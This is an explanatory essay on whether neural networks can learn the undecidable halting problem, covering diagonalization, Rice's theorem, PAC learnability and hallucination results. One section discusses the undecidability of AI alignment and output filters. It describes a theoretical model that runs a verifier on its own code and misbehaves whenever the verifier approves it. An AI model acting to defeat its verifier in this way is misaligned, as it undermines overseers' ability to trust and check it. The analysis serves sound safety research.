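# Can a neural network learn an undecidable property such as halting?

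## The halting problem, Rice's theorem and training on labels

The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and an input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers led logicians to a proof that no algorithm gets the answer right in every case. Engineers can still collect programs, label each one "halts" or "does not halt", and train a neural network to return one of the two answers for any program they give it. The network may have learned the property that the labels stand for, or some easier function that agrees with that property on the training programs. The same doubt arises for other facts about program behaviour, such as whether software ever leaks a password or whether an AI system ever takes an action that its operators have forbidden.

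### Programs that stop and programs that do not

A program, for this purpose, is a finite text in a general-purpose programming language, run on a machine with as much memory as it needs. The choice of language does not affect the theory. Logicians mostly use Turing machines, a bare model in which a finite table of rules, organised into "states", reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Anything a modern language can compute, a Turing machine can compute too. Three programs make good test cases:

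- The **countdown** sets a number to 10, subtracts 1 until it reaches 0, and stops.
- The **plain loop** repeats the instruction "do nothing" forever.
- The **contradiction search** lists, one after another, all the statements provable from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory on which most of modern mathematics rests. It stops if it ever reaches the statement 0 = 1.

The first halts and the second does not. The contradiction search runs forever exactly when ZFC is consistent, meaning that its axioms never yield both a statement and its opposite. Mathematicians assume that ZFC is consistent, but by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the search runs forever. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*,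 turned this idea into an explicit machine with 7,910 states, using a statement about graphs instead of a direct search through proofs. Later machines are far smaller, so a program does not have to be enormous to be hard in this way. The record in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* stood at 215 states on 21 October 2026, for a machine that searches directly for a proof of 0 = 1. That machine uses ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but both systems can prove exactly the same machines non-halting.

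A yes-or-no question about inputs is *decidable* if some algorithm answers it correctly on every input and always finishes. It is *semi-decidable* if an algorithm can confirm each "yes" case in finite time, though it may run forever on "no" cases. Halting is semi-decidable because an algorithm can run the program and wait for it to stop. If it stops, the record of the run is a certificate, a finite object that anyone can use to confirm the answer.

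The difficulty lies only in confirming that a program never halts, and some non-halting programs are easy to confirm. A program that returns to the same point in its text with exactly the same memory contents will repeat forever, so an observer can detect the loop on its second pass. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) makes this point and attributes the difficulty to programs that neither halt nor repeat. The contradiction search is one of these if ZFC is consistent, because its list of theorems keeps growing and its memory is never the same twice. If there were a method for confirming every case of non-halting, one could run it alongside the program itself. One of the two would always finish, so halting would be decidable.

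### The diagonal argument

Suppose someone has written a program H that decides halting. H takes the text of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly returns "halts" or "does not halt". We can use H to build a second program, q, which takes the text of a program p and runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H returns "halts", q enters an infinite loop. If H returns "does not halt", q stops.

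A program's text is a string of symbols, so a program can take its own text as input. If H is a program, so is q, and we can run q on its own text. If H outputs "halts" for this case, q loops forever. If H outputs "does not halt", q stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

The argument makes no assumption about how H works. Whether H is a page of logic or a billion lines of heuristics, the recipe for q produces a particular input on which H fails. H can avoid a wrong answer only if it isn't required to answer every time. If H runs forever on that input, then q does too, and H has given no wrong answer.

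*Time-bounded halting*, the question whether a program halts within T steps for a fixed T, is decidable, because one can run the program for T steps and see whether it stops. For programs of a given size, a large enough T gives the bounded and unbounded questions the same answer, but no algorithm can find such a T for every size. For Turing machines with k states that start on a blank tape, the smallest such T is the Busy Beaver number BB(k), the most steps any of these machines takes before halting. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is at least 47,176,870. Yedidia and Aaronson explain that BB(k) is uncomputable. An algorithm that computed it for every k would decide halting, since a k-state machine still running after BB(k) steps never halts. A computable upper bound would also suffice, so BB(k) outgrows every computable function, and any computable rule for setting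 time limits will cut off some programs that would have halted.

Hamkins and Nenu say that Turing "essentially" proved the halting problem undecidable, which seems fair, though textbooks usually credit him with the whole argument. They found that his 1936 paper never uses the word "halt", since he designed his machines to go on printing digits forever. He proved that it is undecidable whether a machine prints infinitely many digits, and then that it is undecidable whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. The second question amounts to the halting problem, because one can rewrite any program so that it prints a special symbol just before it stops. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential version of the proof in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 book gave the problem its name.

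### Rice's theorem

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) shows that nearly every question about what programs do is undecidable, as halting is. A *semantic property* depends only on which outputs, if any, a program produces for which inputs. Two programs that behave identically in this sense either both have the property or both lack it, however different their code is. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and some do not. Rice's theorem is that no non-trivial semantic property is decidable.

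The proof is a reduction, which shows that a method for deciding the property would also give a method for deciding halting. Take the property "outputs the word *error* on at least one input", and suppose a program D decides it. Let b be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program a halts on an input i, we can write a new program t that, on any input j, first runs a on i, discards the result, and then runs b on j. If a halts on i, t behaves exactly like b, so it has the property. If a runs forever on i, t never reaches b and outputs nothing, so it lacks the property. D's answer about t therefore tells us whether a halts on i. This procedure always finishes, because it only involves writing t and giving its text to D, not running t. Since no program decides halting, D cannot exist.

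The proof in the example relies only on the fact that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. The same proof therefore works for other such properties, like "returns the square of its input". If a program that never outputs anything has the property, as with "never outputs the word *error*" or "never issues a forbidden command", the proof works for the opposite property, and a method that decides one also decides the other.

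Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "while", or properties of how the program uses resources. Computer scientists at Harvey Mudd College contrast Rice's properties with structural questions, such as whether a Turing machine ever uses more than 500 cells of tape on a given input. That question is decidable. The machine has only finitely many possible configurations within 500 cells, so if it runs for long enough it must leave those cells, halt, or repeat a configuration, and an observer can detect each of these. The theorem does not cover time-bounded halting either, because two programs with identical outputs can take very different numbers of steps.

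### What undecidability leaves open

Both theorems rule out only methods that work for all programs. Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

Undecidability does not apply to a single program. The contradiction search either halts or does not, so one of two short algorithms, "print *halts*" and "print *does not halt*", gives the right answer. The difficulty is knowing which one. Independence from ZFC is a different kind of obstacle because it depends on the choice of axioms. If we assume that ZFC is consistent, it follows at once that the search runs forever. For other programs, the question can be settled without a new axiom. Yedidia and Aaronson also built a machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture bearing on the distribution of prime numbers, is false. In 2016 nobody knew whether it halts. On 20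 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a computer-checkable proof of the hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that independent mathematicians had confirmed the steps with several checking programs. That machine therefore runs forever, but the halting problem is still undecidable.

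Restricting the language also helps, but only partly. If a language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins, every program in it halts and the halting question is trivial, but other semantic questions stay hard. Rice observed that his result still holds when one considers only the primitive recursive functions, which are the functions that such languages compute. For any program a and input i, one can write a program in such a language that on input n returns 0 if a halts on i within n steps, and 1 otherwise. This program always halts, but deciding whether it ever returns 0 would also decide whether a halts on i.

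Halting is decidable in principle on any real computer, because its memory is finite and a program with finitely many configurations must eventually stop or repeat one. In practice, waiting for a repeat can take far too long, since even a million bits of memory have 2^1,000,000 possible contents, a number with about 300,000 digits.

### What training on labels produces

Supervised training starts from pairs (p, y), where p is the text of a program and y is its label, 1 for "halts" and 0 for "does not halt". A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes the text of p, coded as numbers, and uses multiplications, additions and a few simple fixed functions to turn it into a score s between 0 and 1. A *loss* measures how badly the score fits the label, commonly −log s when the label is 1 and −log(1 − s) when the label is 0. For the countdown, whose label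 is 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the average loss, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The weights stay fixed after training. To get a yes-or-no answer, one can read a score of at least 0.5 as "halts".

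The labels come from a *labelling procedure*, which might be a run with a time limit, a tool that searches for proofs, a human judge, or a generator that writes programs whose behaviour is known in advance. They are meant to express the *intended function*, which gives the true answer for every program and which no algorithm can compute in full. Someone who labels by running each program for an hour will mark the search for a contradiction in ZFC "does not halt". That label is probably right, but the program would get the same label if it were going to find a contradiction after two hours. The loss depends only on the programs in the training set, and infinitely many functions fit any finite set of labels perfectly but differ on other programs. Among them are *decidable proxies*, which are decidable functions that agree with the intended function on many inputs but not on all.

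The trained predictor is an ordinary program. A computer stores each weight as a finite string of bits. For an input of a given length, the network performs a finite number of arithmetic operations and compares the result with 0.5. The predictor therefore computes a total computable function, meaning one that an algorithm can evaluate on every input in finite time, so the diagonal argument applies to it. This is true however the weights were chosen, because they can be written into the program as constants.

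Newer systems such as language models may write out reasoning before they answer or pick their words partly at random, but neither feature lets them compute anything that no program can. If the length of the reasoning is capped, the model always finishes, but without a cap it may never answer on some inputs. Random word choice means that the model may answer the same question differently each time. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes its output an ordinary function of its input.

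### Four standards of matching

The intended function h(p) is 1 if p halts and 0 if it does not, and g(p) is the predictor's answer. "The network has learned halting" can mean at least four things.

Being correct *on every input* means that g(p) = h(p) for all programs p. The definition of decidability uses this standard, and one wrong answer is enough for g to fail it, even on a program that nobody will ever write.

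One standard requires that, among all programs of length at most n, the fraction on which g and h differ shrinks towards 0 as n increases. The predictor may make infinitely many mistakes, provided they become rare. Whether a predictor meets this standard depends on the programming language, because the language determines what most texts of a given length do.

Suppose programs come from a fixed source D, such as submissions to a coding site, which produces each program with a certain probability. For g to match h *on average over a fixed distribution*, the probability that g(p) ≠ h(p) for a program p drawn from D must be at most some small number ε. Mistakes on programs that D almost never produces add almost nothing to this probability.

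Correctness in the limit allows the predictor to revise its answers. For each program p, it gives a sequence of answers g₁(p), g₂(p), g₃(p), …, which must eventually settle permanently on the correct answer, h(p). No one needs to be able to tell when the sequence has settled. For a predictor that never revises, this standard is as strict as requiring correctness on every input, because its first answer is also its last.

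The contradiction search shows how much these standards differ. If ZFC is consistent, the search never halts, so a network that answers "halts" is wrong. That one error is enough to fail the first standard. It makes no difference by length, because it concerns one program among infinitely many. On average, it counts only as much as the probability D gives that program, which is tiny for any realistic collection of code. In the limit, it does no harm if the predictor later changes its answer to "does not halt" and keeps it. Success by length doesn't guarantee success on average, or the reverse. The programs people write are a tiny and unusual fraction of all texts of the same length, so a predictor could do well on nearly all programs but badly on nearly all the ones people write.

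People disagree about whether a network can learn halting partly because they mean different things by "learn". Those who say a trained network always computes some function other than halting are considering every input. Those who say a network can learn halting to any desired accuracy are considering the average over a fixed distribution of inputs, and both groups can be right about the same network. Those who expect predictions to converge on the truth are assuming that answers can be revised. The view that a network learns whatever procedure produced its labels is harder to classify, because it concerns which function g the network computes, and only indirectly how far g is from the halting function h.

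## The view that a trained network always computes a different function

The strongest case for "no" requires a network to be correct on every input and assumes only that the network always returns an answer. Let N be a trained network that outputs "halts" or "does not halt" for any program text. The construction that ruled out the halting decider H also gives a *contrary program* for N. This program runs N on the program's own text and does the opposite of what N predicts, so N is wrong about it.

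Because N exists, whereas H was hypothetical, the result is a wrong answer from N instead of a contradiction. The contrary program contains N's weights as constants. It uses a standard trick to obtain its own text, which is to include a template of itself with one gap and fill the gap with a copy of the template.

N always finishes, so anyone can find the right answer for the contrary program by running N on it and seeing which branch the program will take. An engineer could then add an exception to N for this one text, but the patched network also always finishes, so it has a contrary program of its own. No finite number of patches is enough. If N were wrong about only finitely many programs, we could put a list of those programs and their right answers in front of N, and the combination would decide halting, which is impossible. Some of the errors are easy to produce by adding comment lines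 to the contrary program, which gives endless versions that each run N on their own text and do the opposite of N's output.

A network that may abstain can avoid these errors, but only by leaving some cases unanswered. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI system A that may answer "don't know". Their program loops if A classifies it as always halting, and stops otherwise. If A never makes a false claim, it cannot classify the program as halting, so the program stops and A has to abstain. Anyone who assumes that A is never wrong can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program halts, but A cannot give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan infer that an accurate system that people trust to be accurate cannot match human reasoning on every problem. I don't think this shows that human minds have a special power, and they distance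 themselves from older arguments for one. A second program that took A's accuracy as an axiom could also give the right answer, and the same construction would then produce a case that the second program could not settle.

### The argument applied to language models

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) apply diagonalization to language models. They treat a model as a total computable function from strings to strings, and training as a series of states of the model, one after each example. They say a model "hallucinates" with respect to a correct function f if each of its states differs from f on at least one string.

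Xu and colleagues begin with any set of models that a program can list, such as all those that run in polynomial time. They arrange all the training states of these models in one sequence and all strings in another, numbering both from 0. They then define f so that its value on string i differs from the outputs of states 0 through i. State k is therefore wrong on string k and every later string, so every state makes infinitely many errors.

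Unlike halting, the function f in these theorems is computable. A program can compute f by running the listed states and choosing another output, though that program cannot itself be on the list. The theorems rule out a training recipe that succeeds for every computable f. One of their examples concerns putting items in order. For any model, there is a computable ordering on which the model, after training on comparisons, gets a further comparison wrong. The ordering depends on the model, and nothing in the proof shows that a model would fail on an ordering people care about, such as the dates of historical events. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world", because their formal world is part of the real one. That conclusion seems hasty, since they define f by contradicting the models in question.

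Halting leaves no such gap, because the halting function is fixed before anyone trains a network, and every computable predictor that always answers is wrong about it infinitely often. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a single correct function can make every computable model wrong infinitely often, and halting is an example. They also argue that the errors can have a tiny total probability, a point covered under the view about fixed distributions.

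Xu and colleagues allow two exemptions. A model that never answers a question outside its training data never hallucinates, and their theorem does not cover models that get information about f from a source other than examples, such as a database. For halting, the second exemption does not rule out errors if the extra source is a program and the combined system always answers, because that system is itself a predictor with a contrary program.

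### Can a network escape because its inputs are short?

A real network's window holds a limited number of bits, L, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and some table gives the right answer for each. Nobody may know how to fill in the table, but it exists, so undecidability alone does not force an error within a fixed window. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, found a similar pattern in a different setting: no algorithm can learn every network from data when the numbers are exact reals, but rounding to a fixed precision removes or eases such limits. They also showed that no algorithm can determine in general which rounded values faithfully represent the original problem.

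The contrary program may also be too long for the window. It contains all of the network's weights, which take up 16 billion bits if there are a billion 16-bit weights. Suppose the window holds up to a million tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each token carries at most about 16.6 bits, so the window holds at most about 16.6 million bits. The contrary program is then nearly a thousand times too long, so N cannot take it in and gives no answer about it.

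Even for inputs of exactly 34 bits, little more than four characters, the table needs 2^34 entries, or about 17.2 billion bits, which is more than the weights can hold. A network that gave the correct answer for every input in a million-token window would have to contain the table in some compressed form.

### A short number that settles every program

The halting answers for all programs of up to n bits can be compressed into one number, K, which is the number of those programs that halt. Any input is written into the program itself. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 texts of up to n bits, so K fits in n + 1 bits. For n = 20, K takes 21 bits and replaces a table with 2,097,151 entries.

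To recover the whole table from K, a procedure can run all the programs in parallel, one step of each in turn, and count those that stop. Once K programs have stopped, the rest will never halt, because K is the number that halt. The procedure always finishes and makes no mistakes, and apart from K, which takes n + 1 bits, it uses only ordinary computation. By this measure, the billion-weight network has room for the count needed to decide halting for nearly all programs up to 2 gigabytes long.

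The procedure cannot finish before the slowest halting program does. The longest finite run among programs of up to n bits is a version of the busy beaver function, measured by program length instead of number of states, so the procedure's running time outgrows every computable function. The information itself, however, grows slowly. *Evolving Busy Beavers* (2025) recounts a proof by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that, given the busy beaver value for n bits, the number of extra bits needed to find the value for n + 1 grows only like the logarithm of n.

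A network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for an input of a given length, so it could store K in its weights and still be unable to use it within that limit.

A counting argument shows that even a cleverer method could not quickly use some other compressed form of the table in a network much smaller than the table. The architecture is the code that takes m bits of weights and a text and returns an answer. For a fixed architecture, there are 2^m possible settings of the weights, each giving a different network.

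1. Program p₁ runs all of these networks on its own text and does the opposite of what the majority predict. At least half of the networks are wrong about p₁.
2. Program p₂ repeats that calculation to find which networks were right about p₁. It then runs only those on its own text, and contradicts their majority.
3. Each later program does the same with the networks that were right about all the earlier programs. The number of survivors at least halves each time, so after m + 1 programs there are none.

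So the network is wrong about at least one of these m + 1 programs, whatever values training gives the weights. Each program contains the architecture's code, which might run to a few thousand lines, and its own number in the series, which takes 34 bits when m is 16 billion. The programs don't contain the trained weights, so they fit easily in the million-token window.

The original contrary program is too long to fit in N's input window, but N still misclassifies a program that does fit. The argument gives no practical way to identify that program, and running any of these programs would require evaluating about 2^16,000,000,000 networks. The argument is irrelevant to how N performs on ordinary code, but it shows that the finite-window reply holds only for networks roughly as large as the table itself.

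### A recipe for longer and longer inputs

Developers can also build a larger network to handle longer programs. Suppose they follow a fixed recipe that, for each length n, generates training programs, labels them, and trains a network Nₙ that reads texts of n bits. If every stage is a computation, with the random numbers fixed in advance, the whole series amounts to one program that takes a text of n bits, trains Nₙ, and runs it on the text. This program always answers, so the diagonal argument applies to it.

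The contrary program for the series contains the training recipe rather than a network's weights. The program measures its own length, trains the network for that length, runs that network on the program's text and does the opposite of what the network predicts. Comments can pad the program to any greater length, so from some length onwards, every network in the series is wrong about at least one program that exactly fills its window. For each n, a perfect network of some size exists, but no recipe of this kind produces a perfect network for every n.

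The argument applies only if the recipe is computable. An oracle, an imagined source of correct answers to an undecidable question, could fill in a correct table at every length. Human labellers would be an exception only if they could do something that no program can. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that known physics gives no reason to expect this of any physical system, which includes people.

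### Finite memory

Halting is decidable in principle on a real computer, because a program still running after 2^M steps on a machine with M bits of memory will never stop. A larger computer can simulate the machine and count the steps.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reply that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger one, which would need a still bigger one to check it, and so on without end. They are right about the regress but overstate the memory required. If the computer being checked has M bits of memory, a counter that goes up to 2^M needs only about M bits, so a checking computer with a little more than twice the memory would do. The real obstacle is time, since even the 2^80 steps they suggest as a tractable limit would take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

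Limiting the programs' memory does not make the network correct either. The m + 1 programs in the counting argument run for an extremely long time, but each needs to store only one setting of the weights at a time, some running totals and the earlier results. For the billion-weight network, that takes perhaps tens of gigabytes. All m + 1 programs fit within a memory limit of that size, and the network is still wrong about at least one of them. A method that ran each program for 2^M steps would get them all right, but the network answers after a fixed amount of arithmetic.

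### Whether a model is aligned

A network can also be the program being predicted, rather than the predictor, and then Rice's theorem applies. Melo and colleagues assume a computable "judge" that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. They call a model aligned if all its outputs pass. Alignment in this sense depends only on what the model outputs for each input, and some programs are aligned while others are not. It is therefore a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm can decide it for arbitrary programs. Their direct argument is again diagonal. A model can run the proposed verifier on its own code, then produce an unacceptable output if the verifier classifies it as aligned and an acceptable one if not.

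Whether this covers what people mean by "aligned" is open to dispute. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) holds that safety depends on what a system does, not on its source code, so Rice's theorem applies directly. Fox objects that a trait of a machine need not be a property of the function it computes. For example, having exactly n states is a non-trivial trait that is easy to check. If a definition of alignment includes how a system reaches its answers or how long it takes, two systems with identical outputs can differ in alignment, and Rice's theorem no longer settles whether alignment is decidable. Alignment could still be undecidable under such a definition, but proving it would take a separate argument.

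The theorem also requires a class of systems rich enough to express any program. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) proves a version of it for recurrent networks, which feed their results back in and may run for any number of steps. The paper defines these networks as machines with unlimited storage, ordinary program instructions and operations on vectors. The ordinary instructions alone can compute anything computable, so the result depends little on the neural part.

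Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, get the same power from the network itself. They construct networks with layers at most four neurons wide that can imitate any Turing machine when someone applies them repeatedly to their own output. The tape sits in the digits of a number. Each 0 on the tape becomes the base-4 digit 1, and each 1 becomes the digit 3, so the tape 0, 1, 1 turns into 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64. They then ask whether any starting point in a given region can lead to a forbidden region. The difficulty depends on how many times the network may run:

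| Use of the network | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|
| One pass | NP-complete: decidable, but known methods can take exponential time |
| At most T passes, with T written as T tally marks | NP-complete |
| At most T passes, with T written in binary | NEXP-complete: decidable, but provably beyond any polynomial-time method |
| No limit on passes | Undecidable, and exactly as hard as halting |

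The undecidable case needs numbers with unlimited digits. If the four numbers that pass from one run to the next had 16 bits each, there would be only 2^64 combinations, and the network would have to repeat itself within that many passes. Checking a fixed network that reads finite inputs once is therefore decidable, however hard that is in practice. A language model that runs in a loop and writes to external files is closer to the undecidable case, because its memory can grow. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports that Ayushi Agarwal has made the same distinction for alignment properties, which are NP-hard to check for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can imitate any Turing machine. Großmann adds that these worst-case results do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

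### Building from verified parts

Melo and colleagues conclude that, because no method can verify the alignment of every model, developers should start from components they have proved to be aligned and combine them only by operations they have proved to preserve alignment. This yields an infinite family of systems whose alignment follows from how they were built. Many aligned systems fall outside the family, but developers don't need to recognise those if they can choose what to build.

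Their simplest example is a filter. The judge tests the model's output, and if the output fails, the system returns a safe default. This works for any model that always halts, but makes the system somewhat less useful. An agent that runs a model in a loop may never finish, so the judge might never receive a final output to test. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the longer published version by Melo, Máximo and colleagues, therefore makes guaranteed halting a design requirement. A counter could force the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a reward function that penalises the system more as time passes, but this guarantees halting only if the system maximises the reward. The counter is the safer choice because it does not depend on whether the system pursues its intended objective, which is the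 question they set out to answer.

They go too far in claiming that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. That is true if there are finitely many possible inputs, because one can in principle test all 2^L inputs of L bits. It is false if inputs can be of any length, as Rice's result for languages with only fixed loops shows. Every system written in such a language halts, but no algorithm can decide which of these systems ever issue a forbidden command.

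The filter still works on such systems, because it tests each output as it appears without having to predict them all. But it requires a computable judge, and for a network that predicts halting, the natural judge would approve true answers and reject false ones. No algorithm can do that for every program. A developer could guarantee that such a network always answers, or that its answers are always in the right format, but not that they are always correct.

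## The view that halting can be learned to any accuracy on a fixed distribution

The programs that a trained network misclassifies are mostly enormous or extremely slow, and people are unlikely to write one by accident. Someone who only needs answers about programs from one source can accept a predictor that is wrong about, say, 1% of them. A learner can reach that accuracy on halting with few examples, though there is no computable limit on how long the learning may take.

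### Probably approximately correct learning

Leslie Valiant introduced the usual definition of learnability in 1984. A learner receives m labelled programs, drawn independently from a source D, and returns a predictor g whose error on D should be at most ε. Because a sample may not represent D well, the learner is allowed to miss this target with some small probability δ.

A learner is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if, for every ε and δ above 0, there is a sample size m such that, for every source D, the learner's predictor g has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of samples of size m must produce a predictor that is wrong about at most 1% of D's programs.

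The task would be trivial if m could depend on D. A learner could memorise the labels in its sample and answer "does not halt" for everything else. Whatever D is, some finite set of programs carries 99% of its probability, so after enough draws the learner has seen nearly everything that D is likely to produce. This works for any yes-or-no question, computable or not. Suzuki and colleagues rely on the same fact when they argue that a language model's errors can have a tiny total probability. But if D is uniform over a million programs, it takes about 4.6 million draws to see 99% of them, and a source of real code may rarely produce the same program twice. A PAC learner has to do well on programs outside its sample.

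### Lathrop's theorem

Lathrop (1996), in *On the Learnability of the Uncomputable*, proved that a learner can reach any accuracy on the halting problem, with any confidence short of certainty, under any probability distribution. The core of the proof is a way of choosing a time limit:

1. Draw m programs from D, each with a correct label.
2. Run every program labelled "halts" until it stops. Because the labels are correct, this step finishes.
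3. Let T be the number of steps that the slowest of them took, or 0 if none of the m programs halts.
4. To predict whether a new program halts, run it for up to T steps. Answer "halts" if it stops in that time and "does not halt" otherwise.

When this predictor answers "halts", it is right, because the program has stopped. It is also right about every program that never halts, including the contradiction search if ZFC is consistent. It is wrong only about programs that halt after more than T steps, so its error rate is the probability that D produces such a program.

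Let q(t) be the probability that a program from D halts but takes more than t steps. As t increases, q(t) falls towards 0, because every halting program stops after finitely many steps, so there is a smallest time t\* for which q(t\*) is at most ε. The predictor is accurate enough if T is at least t\*, so the learner can fail only if T is smaller than t\*, which means that the sample contained no halting program that ran for at least t\* steps. But D produces such programs with probability greater than ε, since otherwise t\* would not be the smallest time for which q is at most ε. A single draw therefore misses them with probability less than 1 − ε, and all m draws miss them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m.

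For 1% error and 95% confidence, the number of draws m must satisfy 0.99^m ≤ 0.05. Since log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.07, 299 draws are enough. For 0.1% error and 99.9% confidence, the same calculation gives 6,905 draws. Neither number depends on the source, the programming language or the length of the programs.

Suppose that 70% of D's programs stop within a thousand steps, 27.5% never stop, 2% stop after a million steps, and 0.5% stop after a trillion. About 78% of samples of 299 programs contain at least one trillion-step program, so T is a trillion and the predictor makes no errors on D. Nearly all the other samples contain a million-step program, so T is a million and the error is 0.5%. Only about one sample in 2,000 contains neither kind, and the error is then above 1%.

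The learner needs so few examples because it has only one number to find, the time limit. If program a stops sooner than program b, no time limit makes the predictor answer "halts" for b and "does not halt" for a. Learning theorists measure the variety of a class of functions by its *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) gives the VC dimension of the time-limit class as 1. The class of all possible tables of answers has infinite VC dimension. If the learner may be any mathematical function, even an uncomputable one, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

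### What the guarantee costs

The procedure depends on correct labels. If someone labels the plain loop "halts", step 2 never finishes. But the labels contribute very little information. The learner could find T just from knowing how many of the 299 programs halt, in the same way that the number K settles halting for all programs up to a given length. This count has 300 possible values, so it fits in 9 bits. No algorithm can supply those 9 bits for every sample, and neither can a labeller who gives up on each program after an hour. That labeller is covered under the view that a network learns its labelling procedure.

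There is also no computable bound on T. If all we know is that D produces programs of up to n bits, the slowest halting program in the sample may be the busy beaver for that length. There is no computable bound even if we know D exactly. Suppose D chooses a length n with probability 1/2^n and then picks a text of n bits at random, so that each text has probability 1/4^n. If ε is smaller than 1/4^n, the predictor must be right about every program of up to n bits. A computable rule for finding a sufficient time limit from ε would therefore let us decide halting.

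Lathrop accordingly gives an expected learning time that depends on the source. It is polynomial in the accuracy and confidence measures and in a high percentile of the lengths and run-times of the programs that halt. That percentile is always finite but can be arbitrarily large, so he concludes that halting is learnable but not polynomially learnable.

Using the predictor also takes a lot of computation. If T is a trillion and the machine runs a billion steps a second, each program that does not stop earlier takes about 17 minutes. A neural network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic would need a shortcut, and no shortcut works in every case. If a method always answered in far fewer than T steps, a program could run the method on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what it predicted before the limit, so the method would be wrong about that program.

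The guarantee also does not extend beyond D. If users submit programs slower than those in the training sample, the error can rise to any level. Someone who wants to defeat the predictor can also write its contrary program, which needs more than T steps just to run the predictor, so the predictor answers "does not halt" and the program then halts.

### Whether this counts as learning halting

Lathrop's theorem shows that halting can be learned if the standard is accuracy on average over a fixed distribution. The learned function is time-bounded halting, a decidable proxy that is wrong about the infinitely many programs that halt after more than T steps, so it does not meet the standard of correctness on every input. With T fixed, the predictor never revises an answer, so it is also not correct in the limit. The theorem does not settle how the error changes as programs get longer, and it is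 consistent with known lower bounds on error, which hold the predictor fixed while the programs grow.

A predictor can have a low average error without having learned anything about halting. If 99% of the programs on a coding site halt, a predictor that always answers "halts" is wrong on only 1% of them. The time-limit predictor does better because it never misses a program that runs forever. However, if its error on that site is also 1%, half of its "does not halt" answers are wrong.

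A more serious reservation is that Lathrop's theorem assumes a learner that already contains an interpreter for the programming language and a definition of halting. This learner uses the 299 examples only to set the time limit T. An untrained neural network has no interpreter or definition of halting, and would have to learn some way of following a program's execution from the labels alone. The class of functions it might compute is vastly larger than the class of time limits, so 299 examples would not normally be enough to single out a good one. The theorem shows that undecidability does not prevent accurate prediction on a fixed source, but it gives no reason to expect that adjusting weights to reduce a loss will find the accurate predictor.

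### Learning a time limit that grows

A fixed T is a crude limit, since longer programs often need more time. In 1975 Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum studied a richer class of approximations to halting. Number all programs 0, 1, 2, … and run each program x with its own number as input. For an approximation f, f(x) is 1 if program x stops within L(x) steps, and 0 otherwise. The limit L(x) must be finite for every x, must never decrease as x increases, and must itself be the running time of some program. Every such f is decidable and is never 1 for a program that doesn't halt.

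The learner in this setting sees f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on in order, rather than a random sample, and after each value it guesses a program for f. It *learns f in the limit* if its guesses eventually settle on one program that computes f on all inputs. Blum and Blum found a single learner that succeeds for every f in the class. Their learner is also reliable, meaning it never settles permanently on a wrong program for any computable function, even one outside the class.

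An easy way to learn a class of functions in the limit is to go down a list of candidate programs and pick the first that fits the data so far. This needs a computable list of programs that always finish and together compute every function in the class. Stephan explains in *Learning Classes of Approximations* that Blum and Blum left open whether such a list exists for their class. In 1999, Stephan and Zeugmann proved in *On the Uniform Learnability of Approximations to Non-Recursive Functions* that it does not. Any computable list that covers the class must also contain programs that run forever on some inputs, so a learner cannot simply wait for each candidate to produce its value.

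Stephan and Zeugmann describe a learner that gets round this. It names the first candidate limit L that it has not yet ruled out, and it rules one out in any of three situations:

- The approximation based on L produces a value that disagrees with the data.
- The computation of L(x + 1) has finished while that of L(x) is still running, so L would have to decrease.
- The data give program x the value 0, but the learner has watched x stop while the computation of L(x) was still running. A limit that long would have given x the value 1.

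Suppose a candidate never produces a limit for some program. If it does produce one for a later program, it breaks the rule against decreasing. If it never produces another, the third test catches it, because f gives the value 0 to infinitely many programs that do halt. (If there were only finitely many of these, one could correct f by hand and decide halting.)

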